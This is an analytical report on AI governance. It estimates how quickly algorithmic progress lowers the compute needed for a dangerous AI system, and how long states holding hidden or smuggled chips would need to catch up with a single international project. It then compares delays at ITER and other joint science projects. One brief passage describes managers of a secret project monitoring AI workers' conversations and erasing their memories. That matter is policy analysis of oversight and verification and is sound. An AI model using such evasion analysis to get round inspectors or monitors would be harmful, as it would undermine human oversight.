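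Estimates of efficiency progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same sequence of ever larger models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The methods in the example stay the same, but the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Long-run estimates such as the 22,000-fold figure therefore count gains from larger compute budgets as research progress.

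Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the distortion is small in the figures that companies use internally. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26, so the gain looks like 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can run its 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain is still 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, during which budgets grow even less. He asks companies to publish the real figures, which would do more than any other evidence to settle the dispute.

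A cap would somewhat slow the development of new ideas even if every useful experiment were small, because researchers could run fewer experiments. But the work would continue, and much of the progress in improving data looks easy to divide into small tests. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks automated researchers could try many data collections and keep what works. The compute needed for a dangerous system would therefore probably keep falling under a cap, though more slowly than it does now, so whoever sets the cap should plan to lower it.

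Byrnes's worry is more serious because he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, one that would not depend on training data and would need very little compute to reach AGI. He believes better learning algorithms have improved language models only a little since the Transformer, by less than a factor of ten from 2018 to 2026. But if he is right about what replaces them, measured rates for language models are almost no help in predicting how much compute a dangerous system would need, and a limit based on today's training runs could fail without much warning. The forecast is hard to quantify because nobody has built such a system, but it is a reason to watch research as well as chips.

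### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for its models that seem to show the pace changing. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the figures so that developers could compare progress and agree on shared safety standards. METR analysed them within days in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which covers 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

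The compute requirement isn't necessarily falling seven times as fast now, because loss also drops when a company trains with more compute. A rate of algorithmic progress has to account for the size of each run. The earlier period was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

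In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, using compute that was already available. This would explain the long flat stretch followed by a jump without any general acceleration. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If it did happen, OpenAI's record would also be a small example of the overhang problem, in which unused ideas accumulated as well as chips.

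Two broad capability indices do not show the same break and kept to their trends. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. For now, the record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how fast outsiders will be able to repeat that improvement.

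Capability can also change substantially while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open models overall.

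If that result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might do less because the companies would have a strong incentive to put more effort into post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and raised the same limitation, that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The result also means that a base model outsiders already have can keep getting more dangerous without another large pretraining run.

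### How methods reach outsiders

Methods have probably spread most through publication. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and the whole industry now builds on it. Every recipe and dataset in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so anyone could have achieved the 44-fold saving. The leading companies publish much less than they know, but open developers still release their own methods and models.

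Staff carry knowledge between companies even when they take no files. A frontier researcher knows which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which ones wasted months. This knowledge would be most valuable for methods whose benefits appear only in large runs, because an outsider could not afford to repeat the tests. The outsider would still need enough chips to use those methods.

Stealing a developer's training methods would reduce the compute a thief needs to train a dangerous system, while stealing a finished model would leave only the compute needed to run it and improve it further. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore don't apply to a stolen model. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is an intermediate case. It requires only access to those outputs, which companies sell to the public, but the copy usually remains weaker than the original.

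A single project could narrow several of these channels. It could stop publishing its methods and keep its strongest models off the market, and if rival companies no longer existed, its staff would have fewer places to take what they know. From 2023 to 2025, followers had a steady supply of new papers and models to learn from as they caught up. If the project cut off that supply, followers should slow down, though nobody has estimated by how much. The AI Futures Project similarly assumes that Chinese developers would slow down if American development stopped.

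Secrecy has drawbacks too, since it gives up the oversight that Plan A gains by making companies publish all their research. The governments in a secret project would still learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in a hidden facility without the others noticing. But publication under Plan A would give the methods to outsiders as well. The case for secrecy over openness is therefore stronger when many chips remain outside the arrangement than when it can restrict chips tightly.

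Even if MacAskill's project kept its research secret, countries that gave up frontier training in return for cheap access to its AI could collect the AI's outputs and train their own models on them. The project could limit how much each customer buys, hide the model's reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. But the more it restricts access, the less reason those countries have to give up frontier training.

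## How long outsiders with their own chips would need to catch up

Better methods are useful only to people with chips to run them on. How soon an outsider could build a dangerous system therefore also depends on excluded compute, the AI chips that a single project or an agreement does not control.

### Who would hold the excluded chips

By January 2026, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the large technology companies' holdings at 21.3 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The world stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to Emberson's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If that rate held through 2026, the stock is now roughly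 50 to 70 million H100 equivalents. The shares below assume 60 million.

Among outsiders, states that refuse to join could hold by far the most chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that binds the United States covers most chips at once. Wang and Parrack estimate that China has between a seventh and a ninth of the American total. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, puts the American share at about 75%, though only of the clusters that Epoch AI tracks, which are a small part of the total. On these figures, China would hold 8 to 11% of the world stock, or five to six million H100 equivalents. All of China's chips would start outside MacAskill's project, whereas a deal between Washington and Beijing would include most of them from the start.

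Members might also hide chips. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports an AI Futures Project estimate that inspectors could track down all but 1.5% of existing chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the same group, quotes a more careful version. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Today that would be 60,000 to 840,000 H100 equivalents. Smuggling could add to the hidden stock after the agreement began. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* acknowledges that the amount of smuggling that goes undetected even now is very uncertain.

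Chips in clusters too small for the rules are harder to count. If 1% of the world stock were in clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, that would be 600,000 chips spread across at least 37,500 places. Epoch AI counts only chips built for AI, so this figure excludes gaming cards in home computers. Consumer hardware is the smallest of these concerns for now, because training one large model across thousands of homes is impractical with current methods. The machines would have to exchange data much faster than home internet connections allow.

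### The calculation

Suppose a dangerous system needs R times as much compute as the outsiders have. The requirement falls by a factor a each year, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the outsiders' stock grows by a factor s. After T years the gap has shrunk by (a × s)^T. The outsiders can build the system once that equals R, so:

catch-up time = ln R / (ln a + ln s)

A hidden cluster that cannot get new chips has s = 1, or slightly less as its chips wear out. A country that keeps adding chips as fast as the world does now has s = 3.3.

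| Gap (R) | Growth of outsiders' stock (s) | a = 1.5 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 1 | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.3 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |

Catch-up time grows with the logarithm of R, so even very good enforcement gains only a limited amount of time. Confiscating 90% of the outsiders' chips makes R ten times larger, which adds about two years if a is 3 and one year if a is 10. Slowing the fall in required compute from tenfold to threefold a year doubles the whole catch-up time when s is 1. Cutting off the supply of new chips also doubles it when a is 3.

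### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes a as given, but somebody has to find the better methods. Outsiders get the full benefit if they can read about these methods in published papers. If they have to find them alone, the number of ideas they can test is limited by how many chips they have for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for research compute, a group with a hundredth of a company's chips does research about one-eighth as fast, even if its staff is as large and as good.

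Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A hidden project would have to recruit some of them without anybody noticing. AI workers could make this easier. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers, with managers able to monitor the AIs' conversations and erase their memories. The essay is about companies, and its author thinks a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, partly because of the power the data centres would draw. A government with a hidden cluster could do the same, though its AI workers would use some of its small stock of chips.

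The chance of catching up also depends on avoiding detection. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance each year of finding a hidden cluster, about half of all such clusters would stay hidden for three years, but only a quarter would for 6.3 years. Faster progress in methods therefore helps a cheat both by bringing the goal closer and by leaving inspectors less time to find the cluster.

All these considerations lengthen the catch-up time, but existing models shorten it. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had released many of them for anyone to download. An outsider who continues training one of these, or a stolen model, starts with part of the work done.

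### MIRI's plan to limit chips and research together

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to both widen the gap and slow its closing. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans everyone, including themselves, from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft's rules are also useful for a plan with a single project, which would face the same outsiders.

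Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Further training of models that predate the agreement could use at most 10^23. Under favourable assumptions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

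To keep s low, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. This is practical because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The main exception is China's own chip industry, and the draft depends on China taking part.

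Finding the existing chips is harder. The table combines the catch-up formula with MIRI's judgements about finding clusters. It assumes, purely for illustration, that a dangerous system takes 10^29 operations to train with today's methods. That is half the size of the training run that Berg and Ho thought an American national project could manage. It also assumes that the outsider has a fixed number of chips and is willing to train for a year.

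| Hidden cluster | How hard it is to find | Wait at a = 3 | Wait at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Easy | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably fairly easy | 5.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 7.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 H100s | Challenging | 11.1 years | 5.3 years |

The year of training comes after the wait. A cheat who linked several clusters would wait less, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on locating old chips as well as tracking new ones. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world stock. If that stock keeps tripling, today's hidden chips will soon be a negligible share of it, but they will still be able to do as much as before.

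The most contentious part of the draft is its ban on research, which would cover general training methods that greatly raise capability or reduce the compute required, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. In monitored training runs, developers could use only techniques from an approved list.

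Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this restriction is necessary. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. A limit of 16 chips would then have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years, and soon afterwards inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress can also jump without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the required compute by a factor of 7.2. A different kind of AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

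The argument is sound, but the ban would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. As the previous section showed, a researcher with one chip could have discovered that the Transformer was better than its predecessor. Inspectors can't find an experiment of that size by looking for power lines or large buildings. They would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, which might stop organised research programmes but would probably miss a few determined people. Even a partly effective ban could reduce a considerably, because improvements would no longer come from a worldwide community that shares its results.

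MIRI considered having the agreement destroy the chips and the factories. A country that then broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The draft keeps them because MIRI believes monitoring can work and wants people to keep the benefits of current AI. MIRI is less optimistic about partial coalitions. It estimates that a pause by the US alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did.

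### The hidden project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project expects a cheater to need much longer. In one branch of its scenario, China secretly keeps about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of that hidden compute for AI research. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project of the size it expects would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

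A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement worked out that the hidden project would reach superintelligence only around 2044. The open race had been about a year away from superintelligence when the slowdown began, so the reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten. The group replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the hidden project would have very little of it.

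Under Greenblatt's model, a catch-up time of a decade or more is at least plausible. The hidden project would have one two-hundredth of the world's research compute, which would make its research about 11 times slower than the world's. But it is fairer to compare the project with a single leading company. If that company had a fifth of the world's research compute, the hidden project would be only about five times slower. The catch-up formula can also give a time well under a decade. With R = 200 and a = 3, a project with a fixed stock of chips would need less than five years, and a would have to be about 1.5 for it to need 14. The estimate of a decade or more therefore holds only if the hidden project gets little help from discoveries made elsewhere.

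The project would also have to stay hidden. The world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At the same power per H100 equivalent, 500,000 of them would draw about a third of a gigawatt. Splitting them into clusters of 10,000 would require 50 sites, and MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate sites of that size.

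The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. In the discussion below the post, it adds that such projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated coding. Anyone who cheated could then start with AI systems that already do much of the research.

Plan A publishes all AI research, which could help hidden projects. To limit this, it makes the legal developers improve their models mainly by using more chips, and holds back progress in methods. Suppose the legal developers want a hundredfold increase in effective compute. If they get it from new chips, a hidden project gains nothing, but if they get it from better methods, which they have to publish, the hidden project also gets up to a hundredfold increase from the chips it already has.

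The drawback of this strategy is a larger overhang, which Davidson calls "dry tinder" in an objection the group reports. The group is open to a version that limits chips more tightly but lets methods improve, which would also be easier to enforce. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks such a version could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

### Whether open research would defeat the limits

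Another commenter in the same discussion thinks limits on data centres will fail as long as researchers may publish freely. Eventually somebody would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and inspectors could not stop everyone who had read it. The commenter thinks governments should therefore restrict publication, as they do with sensitive military technology, and admit only researchers with security clearances to the field. The commenter adds that AI has advanced mainly because researchers shared their discoveries freely.

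Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety claims. He is open to them if governments are willing and someone finds a way to limit the damage. Another participant cited the 90% figure for scale-dependent progress, which is weak evidence about future discoveries.

The critic is right that the plan depends on a low value of a. Plan A would give companies less reason to look for new methods, but academics and hobbyists do not need a commercial reason. If they kept cutting the required compute threefold each year, the hidden project would need about five years to catch up instead of ten. But the critic does not establish that a method for modest hardware exists and could be found in that time. MIRI's ban offers more protection if such a method exists. Otherwise, Plan A's openness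 is the better choice, because outsiders can do little with the published research and everyone can check what the legal developers are doing.

### When the monopoly's time runs out

A monopolist's time runs out once a rival can build a dangerous system, however large the monopolist's lead. Suppose a single project has enough chips to build a dangerous system today, holds back, and adds chips at 3.3 times a year. An outsider has a thousandth as many chips and can never buy more. After six years, the project has more than a million times as many chips as the outsider. But if the compute needed to build a dangerous system falls threefold a year, the outsider can build one a few months after that.

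A large lead can still help if the project uses it to build defences. Stronger AI might find hidden clusters or defend against systems that would be dangerous today, so an outsider would need more capable AI to pose a threat. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring of chips would make everyone confident that no hidden project exists. These defences have to be ready before the first outsider catches up, and that outsider is more likely to be a state with growing stocks of chips than a hobbyist. Alexander argues that once academic hardware is enough, no deal between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

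By the same formula, a ten-year plan would work only if required compute fell slowly. With no new chips for outsiders, it could fall by at most a factor of two a year if the gap is 1,000, or about 1.6 if the gap is 100. Patel and Han's 1.9-fold rate for small models with public methods is just within the first limit. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a gap of 1,000 would close in three years, ending the monopoly.

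## What delays in international science projects suggest

A monopoly that lasts three years, or ten, delays dangerous AI only if the project goes slowly in the meantime. The plans described so far depend on somebody choosing to go slowly. In online debates about centralising AI development, some people argue that nobody would have to make that choice, because joint projects are slow anyway. They expect committees, national quotas and budget votes to delay a joint AI project even if its leaders wanted to hurry.

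Fusion research is the standard example. Some argue that researchers learned quickly in the 1960s, when many groups tried different designs, and that progress slowed sharply once governments put most of the money into a few large machines. Others suspect that slow progress led governments to concentrate the funding. Fusion was so hard without better magnets and materials that only huge machines looked promising, and governments had to pool their money to build them. Defenders of the first argument answer that supporters of one design, the tokamak (a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a very hot gas), won the competition for funding for about half a century, though nobody knows whether a smaller design would have worked better.

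The two sides are partly talking about different effects. Bureaucracy slows work on the chosen design, while concentrated funding leaves other designs untested. Untested designs could matter a lot for AI if Byrnes is right that another kind of system will replace language models. A project that funded only language models would probably not find that system, though an outsider still could.

The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, but it is a weak counterexample. There had been very little Western work on an atomic bomb before it, so its speed mostly reflects the start of a serious effort. AI already has several rich developers who are trying hard.

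### ITER's moving dates

ITER is a giant tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, under construction in southern France. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed an agreement in 2006 to build it. They want it to produce ten times as much fusion power as the power used to heat the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens.

In 2008, the US Department of Energy expected the ITER fusion reactor to produce its first plasma in 2016, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the original date as 2018. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) sets out the two most recent plans.

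| Date of plan | First plasma or start of research | Start of operation with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 (US expectation) | 2016 | – |
| April 2014 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The slip from 2016 to 2034 somewhat exaggerates the delay because the milestone changed. The first plasma once due in 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, and engineers would then have resumed assembling the machine. The research now planned for 2034 will use a much more complete machine. A fairer measure is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs to reach its main goal. In 2014 that was scheduled to begin in 13 years, and in 2024 it was scheduled to begin in 15.

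Much of this delay comes from how the members share the work. Each wants its industry to learn how to build fusion machines, so the members' agencies supply 90% of the project's value as components, as ITER (2016) told the US Congress. For example, Europe and South Korea both make sections of the same steel vessel. The central organisation specifies the parts and fits them together, but it cannot simply switch to another supplier when one is late. After a design review in 2007 called for extensive changes, the organisation took much longer to tell American manufacturers what to build. A 30-month delay in preparing the site held up the work further.

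Limited funding also caused delays. The US planned to spend a flat $225 million a year on its share, because a larger sum would have left less for the rest of its fusion programme. Officials told GAO that this made the schedule long and inefficient. They then requested only $150 million for 2015.

The members were also slow to correct problems they knew about. An outside review in 2013 found that ITER's governing council had failed to act on many recommendations from 2009. The reviewers said the council put off difficult decisions because it relied on consensus. Senior managers had also refused to change the official schedule when staff proposed more realistic dates. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013) reports that consultants also found "cumbersome" decision-making at the agency that manages Europe's contribution.

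Other causes of ITER's delays had little to do with diplomacy. Its largest magnet system has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the previous record holder. Some of the parts that had never been built before were harder to make than engineers had expected, some needed repairs, and Covid closed factories. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding.

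ITER has done better since. In November 2025, it reported that it was slightly ahead of its 2024 plan and had spent less than expected (ITER, 2025). In July 2026, engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. Beating a schedule that is already so late is a modest achievement, but it suggests that a joint project can speed up once its managers have learned how to do the work. This is a reason to doubt that bureaucracy would slow an AI project for ten years.

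### Three other joint projects

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had shorter delays. CERN's member states approved it in 1994, to be built in two stages and reach full energy in 2008. Contributions from non-member countries, including Japan and the United States, then allowed CERN to plan for a single stage and move the date up to 2005. A large cost overrun in 2001 pushed the start back to 2007. In 2007, magnets supplied by an American laboratory failed a pressure test. The first beam circulated in September 2008, but nine days later a faulty electrical connection wrecked part of the machine, and repairs took more than a year. High-energy collisions began in March 2010, at half the design energy.

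President Reagan announced the International Space Station in 1984 and wanted it within a decade. After several redesigns, and after Russia joined in 1993, the partners planned to assemble it between 1997 and 2002. Russia ran short of money for the module that would house the first crews, and the module launched more than two years late, in July 2000. In 2003 the United States lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew, and construction stopped until 2006. The partners finished the main assembly in 2011. The project was delayed by its dependence on a partner for an essential part, and delayed longer by a technical failure in the country that led it.

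The partners in the Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, had hoped to start construction in 2016 and do early science by about 2020. They set a cost cap in 2013, which forced a smaller design, and then spent years negotiating and ratifying a treaty. Construction began in July 2021, and the partners now expect to finish around the end of the decade.

| Project | Earlier target | Result | Main causes of delay |
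|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | First plasma in 2016 | Research planned for 2034 | Shared manufacturing, redesign, slow decisions, technical faults |
| Large Hadron Collider | Operation in 2005 | First beam in 2008, high-energy collisions in 2010 | Cost overrun, magnet and electrical faults |
| Space Station | Assembly complete in 2002 | 2011 | Late Russian module, loss of Columbia |
| Square Kilometre Array | Construction starts in 2016 | 2021 | Cost cap, redesign, treaty |

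### International or merely large

Large projects run late even when only one country builds them. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management, found that only about 8.5% of more than 16,000 large projects kept to both budget and schedule. A high-speed railway in Spain's Basque Country was due to open in 2010 and will open in 2030 at the earliest, as reported in RailMarket's *EU auditors confirm 2030 TEN-T core network deadline missed*. For the five big European transport projects with available data, the average delay is now 17 years. That is close to ITER's delay, even though tunnels and railways are much more familiar technology than fusion.

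So most of the slippage might have happened without foreign partners. International control adds some delays of its own, such as waiting for several parliaments to vote and for several countries to divide up the contracts. But no single government has built its own ITER for comparison, and four projects are too few to estimate how many years those delays added.

The Human Genome Project was international and finished early. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the human genome by 2005. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new private company, soon named Celera, would do the job in three years. Within months, the leaders of the public project had moved their own target to 2003. They announced a rough draft together with Celera in June 2000, and completed the project in April 2003. (They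 left out about 8% of the genome, which the methods of the time could not read.)

Competition was probably not the only reason. Much faster sequencing machines came on the market in the same years, and the work was easy to divide because different laboratories could read different stretches of DNA. Still, the change of target shows how quickly a joint project can decide to hurry. If the leaders of an AI project learned that an outsider was catching up, the members might agree to skip procedures that had slowed them for years. The bureaucratic delay could then disappear when the world most needed it.

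### How much of this would carry over to AI

AI projects need far less custom hardware than ITER. Developers buy thousands of identical chips, and if one supplier's data centre is late, they can often rent space in another. Members of a joint project could send software across borders in seconds and would not need to make matching pieces of a steel vessel on two continents, as ITER's members did. Flyvbjerg's figures suggest that repetition greatly reduces cost overruns. Solar farms, built from many identical panels, exceed their budgets by about 1% on average, compared with 120% for nuclear power stations. These figures don't measure delays, but the problems that raise costs usually cause delays too.

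IT projects are less predictable than solar projects, though. Their average cost overrun in Flyvbjerg's data is 73%, and a minority go disastrously wrong. An AI project would combine hardware that is repetitive and easy to expand, like solar power, with research whose results nobody can schedule.

A joint organisation can also be slow at buying computers. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries. In its 2025 audit, the European Court of Auditors found that adding AI to EuroHPC's responsibilities slowed members' contributions and, in 2024, its spending under one EU programme. EuroHPC also missed its recruitment targets. An AI project's problems would be more like these than like a leaking magnet, but these delays seem to be months or a year or two, far shorter than ITER's 18 years.

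The science projects are also a biased sample, because governments usually share a project when it is too difficult or expensive for one of them. Such projects would tend to run late even with perfect management. A joint AI project would begin with companies that already build frontier models. Its members could keep the existing teams and data centres and change only who directs them, which would avoid much of the start-up delay seen at ITER or the Square Kilometre Array.

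AI systems could also take over much of the work that made earlier projects slow, such as writing specifications, checking designs and coordinating suppliers, but they would not speed up a vote in a national parliament. If AI systems do research ten times as fast as people did, and a council still takes three months to approve each large training run, each approval would delay as much research as people used to do in two and a half years. This is the strongest argument that bureaucracy would matter more in AI than in fusion. Such a delay would also give members a much stronger reason to remove the council's power.

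Pooling compute would also speed up the work, so bureaucracy would cause a net delay only if it slowed the work by more than that. This is possible, but the evidence from other fields is too weak to predict it, so a treaty would still need explicit limits on speed.

### Slow projects and fast outsiders

ITER's delays did not stop others from working on fusion. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) counts at least 45 companies developing commercial fusion, and some researchers think they may reach important milestones before ITER does. In an industry survey, 89% of private fusion companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of the 2030s. Companies that depend on investors have an incentive to give optimistic dates, but their target falls in the same decade that ITER plans to start using its main fuel, and ITER will never generate electricity. The European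 Court of Auditors lists this competition among the risks to ITER's relevance.

A slow AI project without a ban would have the same weakness. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research, and finally combine their resources to scale up AI. But Brundage acknowledges in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that nothing in the first two steps stops AI progress elsewhere. If the secure data centres were three years late, the race would continue for three more years. The same would be true of a treaty that took as long to ratify as the Square Kilometre Array's.

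If the ban came first, the three years would be a real delay, because members would have to accept a halt in frontier development while they argued about voting shares and building sites. Companies whose income depends on new models would lobby to shorten the halt.

### Whether accidental delay would help alignment

Bureaucracy could slow safety researchers as much as everyone else. Suppose that at full speed, developers would build a dangerous system in 24 months, and safety researchers would complete 24 months of work by then. The table shows what happens if the project slows development and safety research by different amounts.

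| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of safety research | Time until the dangerous system | Safety work completed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 24 months | 24 months' worth |
| 50% | 50% | 48 months | 24 months' worth |
| 50% | 75% | 48 months | 36 months' worth |
| 75% | 50% | 32 months | 16 months' worth |

If everything runs at half speed, the calendar delay is two years and the useful time is zero. The scenario in the last row is worse than no delay. It could happen if governments had paid for results, so the project's leaders protected large training runs from the bureaucracy while safety researchers waited for permission to examine the models.

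Researchers outside the project would gain more. A university team that kept working at its normal speed would have all 48 months. But it would need access to the strongest models, which a secretive project might refuse. Brundage wants the project to let outside scientists study its models through specially designed software or on site. Such access would probably do more for alignment than the project's own slowness.

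ITER's managers put some of their delay to good use. The 2024 plan adds tests of the magnets before installation and more time to check the finished machine. It also switches the reactor's inner wall from beryllium, which is toxic to workers, to tungsten. If a data centre were late, an AI project could likewise use the time to test its existing models for longer. It would have to plan those tests and keep staff and chips available for them.

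Being slow did not by itself make ITER careful. The project was already years late in 2013 when reviewers told it to instil a nuclear safety culture and simplify its bureaucracy, according to Fusion Power Associates, a fusion advocacy group. Slow decisions can leave known faults in place, and an AI project's council might take as long to approve a new safety measure as a new model.

The effect of slow voting therefore depends on what happens when the members cannot agree. Deadlock delays a larger training run if the charter requires two thirds of the votes to approve it. If the charter instead requires two thirds to stop training, deadlock lets training continue, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. MacAskill's proposal requires two thirds for major decisions, so it matters a great deal which decisions count as major and what the project does until the members agree.

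Even under the cautious rule, the delay would come when members disagreed, which may not be when researchers could learn the most. ITER lost time on site preparation, specifications and manufacturing. An AI project might similarly lose two years on contracts and recruitment, then pass through the most dangerous stage in a few months, because by then AI systems would be doing most of the work and the members would have settled their disputes.

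Brundage accepts that a joint project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He wants it to have some aversion to risk and some need for consensus, but warns that too much would make it useless. He suggests leaving work such as chip design to private companies that do it well, and planning in advance how to close the project if it fails. He also worries that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the joint one down and catch up.

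### Delay as a reason to leave

Members of a slow project may lose patience. The United States left ITER in 1999 because Congress thought the design too large, too expensive and technically unsound. The remaining countries cut the size and cost, and the United States returned in 2003. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reports that Congress was pressing to leave again about a decade later. ITER's council responded by agreeing to replace the director general and cut the number of senior managers by at least half.

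The agreement makes it hard to leave. No member could withdraw for the first ten years, and any that leaves must still pay its full share of construction. The European Union, as host, may not withdraw at all. These rules may have helped ITER survive. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions over its war in Ukraine, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports, and the EU still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the project.

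An AI treaty could copy ITER's exit rules, but members would be much more tempted to break them. A country that left ITER would have a few components and no reactor, while one that left an AI project might take trained staff, knowledge of the methods and perhaps a copy of the strongest model. If it controlled enough chips, it could start racing within weeks. Its government could more easily defend leaving if the project had spent years missing its own deadlines. Members might tolerate a slow pace they had agreed on for safety, especially if they could see the research it made possible, but they would have less reason to tolerate delays caused by contract disputes.

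## What past holders of a technological monopoly did with their lead

A single project would have no close rival, at least for some years, so its leaders could go slowly. Four American organisations have been in a similar position: the nuclear weapons programme from 1945 to 1949, NASA after the first Moon landing, the Bell System telephone monopoly, and the chip maker Intel in the 2010s.

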